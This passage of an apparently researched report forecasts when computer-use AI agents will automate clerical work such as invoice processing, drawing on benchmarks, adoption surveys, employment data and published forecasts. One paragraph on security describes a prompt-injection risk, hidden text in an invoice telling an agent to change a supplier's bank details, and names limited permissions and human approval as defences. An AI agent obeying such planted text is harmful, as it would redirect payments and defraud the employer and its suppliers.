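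Li and colleagues expect that partial automation will often remain the cheapest choice, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the earlier ones. Token spending on OSWorld 2.0 follows a similar pattern at any one time. But new models can make the same accuracy much cheaper, so today's cheapest arrangement may not remain the cheapest.

The 23% figure shouldn't be applied directly to office agents, because Svanberg and colleagues assumed that most tasks would need a specially trained system and doubted that general models would replace such systems. General models now complete nearly all of Artificial Analysis' tasks in ordinary office programs. Their developers spread the cost of training over millions of customers, so their costs are more like those of the shared systems in both papers than those of the bakery's camera.

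Each office still has to pay for its own connections, instructions and tests. None of these studies measured that cost for computer-use agents, but the computer-vision figures give a rough idea of it. In the earlier example, an agent with an 80% success rate saves $4 per task. A clerk who did nothing else would complete about 6,300 such tasks a year, so the agent would save about $25,000 a year per clerk. Svanberg and colleagues' lowest estimate for an engineering team is $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year for five years. At that cost, an office would need more than six such clerks to break even. At the standard estimate, it would need about 24. An office with one such clerk would lose money if it spent more than about $25,000 a year on set-up and maintenance.

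## From capable agents to adoption and fewer jobs

An employer can take years to start using an agent that would save it money. It may then keep all its clerks, or it may already have fewer because it stopped hiring when it expected to adopt the agent. Forecasters therefore need separate evidence on adoption and on jobs.

### Why employers wait

An agent can work only in systems it can log in to. A hospital's billing clerk has a personal account with permissions that somebody approved. Before an agent can do the same work, the hospital has to decide which records the agent may open and how large a payment it may enter. If an outside company runs the billing software, the contract may forbid automated users.

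The employer also remains responsible for what the agent does. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about a discounted fare. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers. Employers are liable for clerks' mistakes too, but they have long experience of training and supervising them.

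Security is a harder problem, because an agent reads whatever is on the screen, including text from strangers. Someone could hide text in an invoice telling the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent might do it. The employer can limit the agent's permissions or have a person approve every payment, but both reduce the savings.

Many offices also divide work between people to prevent theft. If one clerk enters payments and another approves them, neither can easily steal. An agent that does both jobs removes that protection, so the firm has to redesign the process before automating it. The firm needs the clerks' help because they know the unwritten exceptions, but they have little reason to share them if the agent may replace them. In some countries, the employer must also consult a union or works council.

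Better models can make some of these problems easier, but companies still have to wait for software contracts to expire and negotiate with unions. McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan, quoted in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, thinks the limit on AI's benefits is increasingly an organization's ability to absorb change.

### How many businesses use AI

The most detailed US figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed responses to extra questions on AI that the bureau asked from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of only around 10%, so the results could be off if businesses that use AI were more or less willing to reply than others.

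Other surveys give much higher estimates than the Census Bureau's. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 78% of the American firms reported some use of AI. The latest Census figure is 25.0%, according to a Goldman Sachs report cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

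| Survey | Period | What it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census supplement | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms using AI in a business function | 18% |
| Census supplement | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Census supplement | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | 23% |
| Census main survey | Late 2026 | Establishments using AI in a business function | 25.0% |
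| Executive survey | November 2025 to January 2026 | US firms with any current use | 78% |

Part of the difference comes from weighting. In the 18% figure, a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 30,000. The 32% figure weights firms by employment, which makes it more useful for forecasting jobs. It doesn't mean that 32% of workers use AI, because all of a bank's employees are counted even if only one department uses AI.

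The Census Bureau also changed its question about AI use in November 2025. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the old question asked about AI in "producing goods or services", while the new one asks about any business function. A forecaster who joined the old and new series could mistake the effect of the new wording for a surge in adoption, just as agents were passing the human baseline on OSWorld.

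Businesses have become fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed reports a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison of predicted and actual use. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. In Lichtenberg's figures, use has since run 2.3 percentage points ahead of businesses' predictions.

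These surveys count any use of AI, so they set only an upper limit on the use of computer-use agents. Bonney and colleagues found that among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing and 47% for document analysis. Neither task requires an agent to operate office software. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks, and of those that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

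Some published projections assume much faster adoption. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, projected the exposure of 236 occupations, including clerical ones, to agents that complete whole workflows. Their formula for adoption in the San Francisco Bay Area is

*V* = 0.92/(1 + e^(−0.85(*t* − 2024.25)))

where *t* is the year. At the start of 2026, it gives 75%. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI at all. The Bay Area may be ahead of the rest of the country, but agents are only one kind of AI, so the assumed curve is probably too high. A projection based on it would date the effects on clerks too early.

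### What people bring to AI

Records of conversations with chatbots show which tasks people use AI for. Somerstep and colleagues matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations from a public collection to the tasks in O\*NET. They found ChatGPT use for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations. That share was 4% in the earlier Anthropic Economic Index, which used conversations with Claude.

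Both figures are probably too low for late 2026. Many of the public conversations were with old models such as GPT-3.5, and tasks people seldom discuss with a chatbot fall below the threshold for counting. Still, people seem to have used AI for parts of many jobs rather than for most of any one job. Business, finance, programming and the arts were especially well represented compared with their share of US employment. Somerstep and colleagues do not list office and administrative support among these fields.

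Chat records are a poor guide to automation inside companies. An agent that processes a firm's invoices every night doesn't appear in a collection of public chats. Later releases of Anthropic's index also cover requests that companies' software sends directly to Claude, so they can capture some of this work.

### Three ways to use AI in customer service

Customer service has some of the best-documented deployments, though most involve chatbots or voice systems rather than computer-use agents. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time staff. In 2025, its chief executive said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

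Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts more quickly. In July 2025, it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union disputed this, reporting that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime. The bank had misjudged how much work would be left with the bot in place, and in August it apologized and let the workers keep their jobs.

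Other employers give the AI to their staff. Lee summarizes a field study of customer support in which AI made workers more productive, mainly those with less experience. An employer could use that gain to answer customers faster or to hire fewer people, so we can't predict the number of jobs from productivity alone.

### Why adoption may not cut jobs

Suppose an office has ten clerks who spend 40% of their time on invoices, and an agent takes over all of that work. If nothing else changes, six clerks can do the rest. An office with only one clerk still needs someone to answer the telephone, so it can't cut the job. It can reduce the clerk's hours or, more likely, give the clerk other work.

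Demand can also grow, but the remaining work would have to increase by two-thirds to keep all ten clerks busy. That seems unlikely for most record-keeping, because a firm doesn't issue more invoices just because they are cheaper to process. Customer service may be different, since people ask more questions when getting answers is quick and easy.

Gupta and Kumar argue that AI agents will cut jobs more deeply than earlier automation did, because agents can coordinate a whole workflow. In their example, an agent closes a company's monthly books at 80% of a bookkeeper's quality, and one person catches the remaining errors of 50 such agents. The company would then have reason to eliminate the bookkeepers' jobs instead of giving them the remaining 20% of the tasks. The example depends on how long checking takes. If it takes 27% as long as doing the work, as in the GDPval figure used earlier, one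 person working at a bookkeeper's pace could check fewer than four agents that each replaced one bookkeeper.

### Why jobs may fall early

Employers can also act on what they expect agents to do. A firm that thinks it will need fewer clerks in two years has little reason to train a new one now. In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, gives this as one reason for weak demand for new graduates. Another is that the number of young graduates is growing faster than the number of jobs that require a degree.

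A company may also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not the AI can do their work. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm tracks announced layoffs, made this point in April 2026.

Outsourcing makes early job cuts easier. A company that buys customer service or data entry from a contractor can let the contract lapse or order fewer hours. The contractor's workers, who may be in another country, then lose their jobs, while the company's own headcount stays the same. Surveys of employers about their own staff would miss these losses.

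Layoffs can also lag behind adoption. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If that pattern holds, a recession in 2028 could trigger layoffs made possible by agents that firms had been using since 2026.

### What employers report

Most employers report no change in jobs so far. In the four-country survey, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment over three years, and 89% said it had not affected labor productivity. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found AI-related employment cuts at only 2% of firms. Cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in it. After accounting for those two factors, workers' own use of AI had no significant link to cuts,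 so a forecaster should pay more attention to how firms redesign their processes than to how many employees use a chatbot.

McKinsey's 2026 survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* shows that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected a reduction in the following year. If the same proportion of expectations came true, about 17% would report a reduction in 2027. That estimate is rough because respondents may not know their whole organization and may not be the same people each year.

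Layoffs that companies attribute to AI have not risen steadily. Goldman counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. Challenger's firm recorded a peak of 38,579 in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. These counts miss hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies, but they may include cuts that companies blamed on AI because blaming weak sales would have looked worse. In June, Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

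A few results concern work closer to clerical jobs. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in customer service, and *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Goldman memo from October found effects spreading to administrative services. Goldman's researchers consider their estimates of AI's effect on employment too pessimistic, partly because they leave out the extra demand that higher productivity would create. In an Atlanta Fed (2026) survey, firms in professional and business services expected AI to reduce their hiring of workers without degrees by 1.8%.

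### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records can show changes that executives don't notice or don't attribute to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by how much language models could help with their tasks.

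Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers came from reduced hiring, and the rate at which they left their jobs fell in both groups of occupations.

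The 19% figure covers exposed occupations that include software development, so it is not an estimate for clerks alone. The gap remained when the researchers excluded computer occupations and technology firms, so programmers can't account for all of it. It also appeared in jobs that don't require a college degree, which include many clerical jobs.

The number of jobs involved is small compared with total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers is at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Overall employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of job losses across the economy.

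To test other explanations, the researchers compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, this time in firms with records since 2018. They then adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, how many of its workers have degrees and how much they work from home. The table gives the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed. The 95% intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

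| Allowing for | Relative change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Education | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half. With all three controls, the data are compatible with no effect. The education result is hard to interpret because graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing them because it is good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. In the second case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

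Two other results favor AI as a cause. The losses were concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's index, people hand whole tasks to Claude, and not in those where they mainly use it to assist their own work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But employment in the more and less exposed occupations had already moved differently before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

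The ADP sample also includes few very small firms and leaves out firms that weren't in the data for the whole period. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the gap is smaller in national surveys. Much of the difference between the ADP data and the surveys is in education, health care and public administration, all of which employ many clerks.

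### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, researchers from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. They projected the growth of 2005 to 2019 forward to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, and compared that with the actual 31.9 million (method described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

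The size of the shortfall depends on the years used for the trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extended the 2015 to 2019 trend for five white-collar industries and found a shortfall of 3 million jobs, or about 8%. The trend was growth of 1.9% a year, and using about 1.2% instead would halve the shortfall. Levanon chose those years because growth was steady, but they were also part of a long economic expansion.

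Both estimates measure how far employment is below a trend, but not how much of that gap AI caused. The November researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Levanon replies that the effect of a temporary shock should fade, yet the gap he measured kept widening, and the technology industry, which was best known for overhiring, accounts for less than a tenth of it.

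Levanon's figure of 3 million is also a poor measure of lost clerical jobs. He counts everyone in the five industries, so his total includes lawyers and consultants but leaves out billing clerks in hospitals and secretaries in schools.

### Clerks in the official statistics

Official job counts are broken down by occupation, so they can separate a hospital's clerks from its nurses, but they are published slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey found 17.75 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2025. That was seven months before agents passed the human baseline on OSWorld, so the figure can't show how those agents affected employment.

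Later counts will also include the older decline that the bureau partly attributes to phone systems and electronic filing. If clerical employment falls by 1% next year, a forecaster can't attribute the whole fall to agents, because some of it would have happened anyway. The useful figure is the difference from the earlier trend, but calculating it requires choosing a baseline, which is also a problem when estimating the missing white-collar jobs.

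*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey projection, estimates that 6 to 16 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Office and administrative support is one of the main declining groups. Where the number falls in that range depends on how fast employers adopt automation and how much that reduces demand for workers, neither of which benchmark scores measure.

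### What the order of events can show

The main changes in jobs began well before agents reached the human baseline, even on short computer tasks.

| Date | Agents | Adoption and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Starting point for the 19% shortfall |
| April 2023 | | White-collar employment starts to fall |
| July 2025 | Best score on OSWorld-Verified is 60.76% | Young workers' shortfall is 15% |
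| December 2025 | Agents pass the human baseline on OSWorld's short tasks | About 18% of US firms use AI |
| May 2026 | | AI-attributed layoffs peak at 38,579 |
| June 2026 | Best agent completes 20.6% of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0 | Young workers' shortfall is 19% |
| October 2026 | | AI-attributed layoffs fall to 1,265 |

Computer-use agents with human-level scores can't have caused the first 15 points of the shortfall, because none existed yet. The shortfall grew by about 0.47 points a month up to July 2025 and 0.36 points a month over the next 11 months, so there is no sign that it accelerated when agents passed the baseline. However, six months is a short time for employers to respond, and a small change would be hard to see in rounded percentages.

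The dates don't rule out AI more generally as a cause. Chatbots could draft letters and answer routine questions long before agents could operate office software, and employers may have stopped hiring because they expected further progress. But ChatGPT arrived while interest rates were rising and companies were ending their pandemic hiring boom. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out that white-collar industries began cutting jobs long before AI threatened widespread losses.

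Causation can also run the other way. Lee notes that labor shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI. Offices that can't find billing clerks may buy agents, and a researcher would then see fewer clerks where there are more agents, even though the agents replaced nobody.

Researchers could learn more by comparing clerks within the same firms. If agents are causing the job losses, jobs that consist mostly of work in a browser should decline faster than jobs that consist mostly of telephone calls, and the difference should grow after a firm gives agents access to its systems. Hiring freezes would complicate this comparison. If a firm stopped replacing clerks a year before it adopted an agent, much of the decline would come before adoption, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the agent had little effect.

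## Published dates for office automation and a worked forecast

Published forecasts of when office work will be automated range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and how fast employers will adopt it, and they are also predicting different events.

The earliest date comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks done at a computer within a year or 18 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* also quotes him predicting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". It is unclear whether "fully automate" means that AI will be able to do these tasks or that it will actually be used to do them.

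Other forecasters have given probabilities for more exact targets. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer tried AI agents on three of their own work tasks and estimated when agents would succeed at each. In January 2026, Cotra made predictions about event planning, then graded them in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists and four other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) combines forecasts from anyone who registers on its site, and the figures here are from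 December 5, 2026.

| Forecaster | Target | Date and probability | Role of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | AI fully automates most professional computer tasks | By August 2027, no probability | None named in the forecast |
| Epoch AI | An agent moves a finished article to two websites, which takes a person two hours | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by mid-2028 | METR's trend, allowing for shorter computer-use horizons |
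| Cotra | AI organizes a birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% by the end of 2026 | None, a real task |
| Cotra | AI organizes a wedding for 100 guests | 20% by the end of 2026 | None, a real task |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 50% by 2030 | The target is METR's benchmark |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens | None, a majority of the panel must agree |
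| Karger and colleagues, economists | "Rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses clerical workers, among others | 14% by 2030 | Written scenarios instead of scores |
| Metaculus | Change in US employment of financial specialists since 2025 | Median of −3.3% in 2030 and −9.7% in 2035 | None in this question |

### Disagreements about what AI will be able to do

The experts' median of 2050 is much too late to use as a date for clerical work. Their target requires an AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks. An AI that did all of a clerk's computer work but didn't outperform nine in ten lawyers wouldn't count. The median also assumes that the event happens before 2100. With an 80% chance of that, the probability by 2050 is only about 40%.

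The economists' 14% is hard to apply to clerks for a similar reason. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, AI surpasses clerical workers and customer service agents, but it can also write prize-quality books and control robots in any home or factory. Respondents chose the scenario that fitted best overall, so AI probably has a higher than 14% chance of matching clerks by 2030, even though the study counts an ability only once AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

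Epoch AI's publishing task is the closest of these targets to clerical work. In February, Claude couldn't reliably copy the text from one site to another, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. By September, the best agents completed 30% to 45% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. That suggests agents may be able to do the publishing task before mid-2028, although live websites could be harder than the benchmark's private ones.

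The forecasters who relied on METR's benchmark have mostly been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the best 80% horizon on software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. Cotra found in August that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, though most of the surprise came from mathematics. It was unclear whether an agent could organize a birthday party, and agents were still far from being able to organize a wedding. Planning either event means dealing with guests and suppliers, so these results are a reason to expect slower progress on clerical work that involves other people.

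### Disagreements about what employers will do

Forecasters can disagree sharply even when they assume the same technology. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Karger and colleagues found that the median economist expected 5% unemployment in 2030, and only 6% if AI progress was rapid.

The same economists expected fewer general and keyboard clerks by 2030, but a slightly larger share of the labor force in white-collar work, up from 20.4% to 21.0%. They expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of work hours by then, or 24.2% if progress was rapid enough that AI could do most office work as cheaply and reliably as people. They expected modest effects mainly because they thought adoption would be slow, and they compared AI with electricity and personal computers.

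Karger and colleagues also measured what the economists disagreed about. Different views about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 11.6% of the variation in forecasts of the share of adults in the labor force in 2030, while different views about AI progress accounted for 0.2%. Nearly all the rest was the economists' uncertainty about their own answers. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued instead that people disagree mainly about the technology. Both could be right about different people, since the survey covered few of the AI industry's boldest forecasters. Also, two economists who imagined different versions of "rapid progress" would appear to disagree about economics.

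Metaculus' median forecast is that total US employment will be 0.9% lower in 2030 than in 2025, but 0.9% higher if AI benchmark scores stagnate. For 2035, the figures are −2.2% and +0.7%. Continued progress on benchmarks therefore lowers expected employment by about two percentage points in 2030 and three in 2035. The comparison is rough because some forecasters answered only one of the two questions. Metaculus also has no forecast for clerks as a group.

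### A forecast for supplier invoices

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by forecasting when one narrow task will be automated, such as a clerk's monthly check of a supplier's invoices. The clerk finds the month's invoices, compares them with the orders and delivery records, enters them in the accounting system, and lists anything that doesn't match the supplier's statement. If each supplier sends 16 invoices a month and each invoice takes six minutes, one supplier's account takes 96 minutes, about as long as the median task in OSWorld 2.0.

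The task includes listing the mismatches but not settling them. A manager may have agreed to a higher price by phone, and an agent can't know that. Epoch AI cited this kind of missing context as a reason AI hadn't automated email, even though models could already write good emails.

The calculation starts from the current computer-use time horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed half the time. Two rough estimates of it overlap:

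- **From office workflows.** In September, results for leading agents on OSWorld 2.0 ranged from 31.4% to 44.3%. With METR's formula and a slope of 0.6, those scores correspond to horizons of 39 to 74 minutes.
- **From software tasks.** Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, in which the best models finish tasks that take a person about a week. METR found in 2025 that computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Dividing 40 hours by those ratios gives 24 to 60 minutes.

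The forecast below starts from 48 minutes in December 2026, which is within both ranges. It uses two doubling times, the four months estimated from OSWorld's scores and the seven months of METR's long-run trend. Each requirement adds a delay:

| Requirement | Doublings | Delay at 4 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 48 times longer | 5.6 | 22 months | 39 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
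| 99% success instead of 50% | 7.7 | 31 months | 54 months |

A delay has to be counted from a stated date. In July 2025, agents completed about half of OSWorld's two-minute tasks. A forecaster could have added 22 to 39 months to that date and predicted the same success rate on 96-minute tasks between May 2027 and October 2028. By September 2026, agents were already close to that rate on 96-minute tasks. Adding the 22 months to today's date would ignore the progress since July 2025.

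A 48-minute horizon has to double only once to match the 96-minute account. A single invoice takes six minutes, an eighth of the 48-minute horizon, and the formula already predicts an 86% chance of success on it.

| Work given to the agent | Required success | Date at 4 months | Date at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice | 80% | Already reached | Already reached |
| One invoice | 95% | July 2027 | January 2028 |
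| One invoice | 99% | June 2028 | August 2029 |
| Whole account | 50% | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| Whole account | 80% | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| Whole account | 99% | October 2029 | December 2031 |

The 99% dates are the least certain, because they come from extending the formula far beyond METR's data. If the slope were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the date for whole accounts at the faster rate would move from October 2029 to April 2030, and a slope of 0.7 would move it to June 2029.

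### Shortening the wait

An office can start using the agent before it reaches 99%. It can give the agent one invoice at a time, so that one mistake doesn't spoil the whole account, and use ordinary software to compare each entry with the order and the delivery record. If the agent got 95% of invoices right and the software caught four-fifths of its errors, only one invoice in 100 would contain an uncaught mistake. The office would then reach the 99% standard 11 to 19 months before the agent reached it alone.

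A clerk can also check the agent's work and redo every failure. If checking takes 27% as long as the task, the figure used earlier for documents, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time leaves the clerk with 47% of the original work, 27% for checking and 20% for redoing failures. That would be enough to halve the number of people who process invoices if the number of invoices stayed the same.

Price is unlikely to cause much further delay if the office chooses its model carefully. At $31 an hour, an invoice that takes a clerk six minutes costs $3.10 in the clerk's time. If the agent succeeds on 86% of invoices and every invoice is checked, it saves money when a run costs less than about $1.80. In the short browser tasks described earlier, GPT-6.1 Terra cost far less than that and Claude Opus 5.5 cost more.

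### From feasibility to adoption and jobs

The remaining delays depend on the employer, and no benchmark measures them. The forecast assumes that connecting the agent, setting its permissions and testing it takes six months to three years. The longer figure is for an office that must wait for a software contract to end.

It then assumes that the number of people who process invoices falls by half one to five years after adoption. The five-year figure comes from a forecaster on Metaculus, who noted that employment of photographic process workers took from 2010 to 2015 to fall by half, even though the technology they worked with was already more or less obsolete.

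| Arrangement | Technical feasibility | Adoption by an employer | Half the posts gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice at a time, with a clerk checking | Already reached | June 2027 to December 2029 | June 2028 to December 2034 |
| Whole accounts at 80%, with a clerk checking | January to November 2028 | July 2028 to November 2031 | July 2029 to November 2036 |
| Whole accounts at 99%, without checks | October 2029 to December 2031 | April 2030 to December 2034 | April 2031 to December 2039 |

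Each range combines the fastest assumptions at one end and the slowest at the other, so the ends are less likely than the middle. A reasonable single guess is that a typical employer will use agents for most of its invoices around 2029 and have half as many people processing them in the early 2030s. The first jobs could disappear sooner if employers stop hiring before agents take over the work, as some already seem to have done.

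The adoption dates for whole accounts with a clerk checking span 40 months. Ten of those months come from the choice of doubling time and 30 from the employer's delay. A forecaster who wants to narrow this range would learn more from asking companies when their software contracts end than from another benchmark score.

These dates can also fit the small changes in total employment that economists expect. If invoices took up a tenth of all clerical hours, halving the number of people needed to process them would reduce clerical work by only 5%.

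### What would change the dates most

Tests on real invoices could change these dates the most. Naam found that horizons on OpenAI's research work fell short of benchmark estimates by a factor of 33. If the same were true of invoices, horizons would need to double five more times, which would delay every date not yet reached by 20 to 35 months. Even single invoices would not yet be feasible at an 80% success rate. The real shortfall is probably smaller because invoices are much tidier than research, but OSWorld scores can't confirm this.

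An office could find out by running an agent five times on several hundred of last year's invoices, whose correct entries the office already knows. If the agent failed almost only on credit notes, the office could give those to a clerk and stop checking the rest, perhaps years before the 99% dates above.

An error in METR's measurements of how long tasks take people would change the forecast less. A systematic error by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated would move the date five to eight months earlier or later. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling at most.

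A change in the doubling time matters most for unchecked work, because it needs the most doublings. Each month added to the doubling time makes the forecast date for whole accounts about three months later at 80% success and almost nine months later at 99%. Faisal reports a recent doubling time of 3.6 months on software tasks, slightly shorter than the shortest used here.

The horizon's doubling time could become much shorter if AI speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If the horizon for office tasks doubled every two months instead of every four, agents would handle whole accounts without checks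 by May 2028 instead of October 2029.

That would be a risky assumption for invoices because the estimate concerns general capability at one company, and the four-month rate already includes some of the recent acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well the figure is supported.

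Faster checking could cut the clerk's hours sooner, even if agents improve no faster. When checks take 27% of the task's time, an agent has to succeed on 77% of whole accounts before the office can halve those hours. If better software reduced the checks to 5%, 55% of accounts would be enough. Agents would reach that rate seven to 12 months sooner, as early as May 2027.
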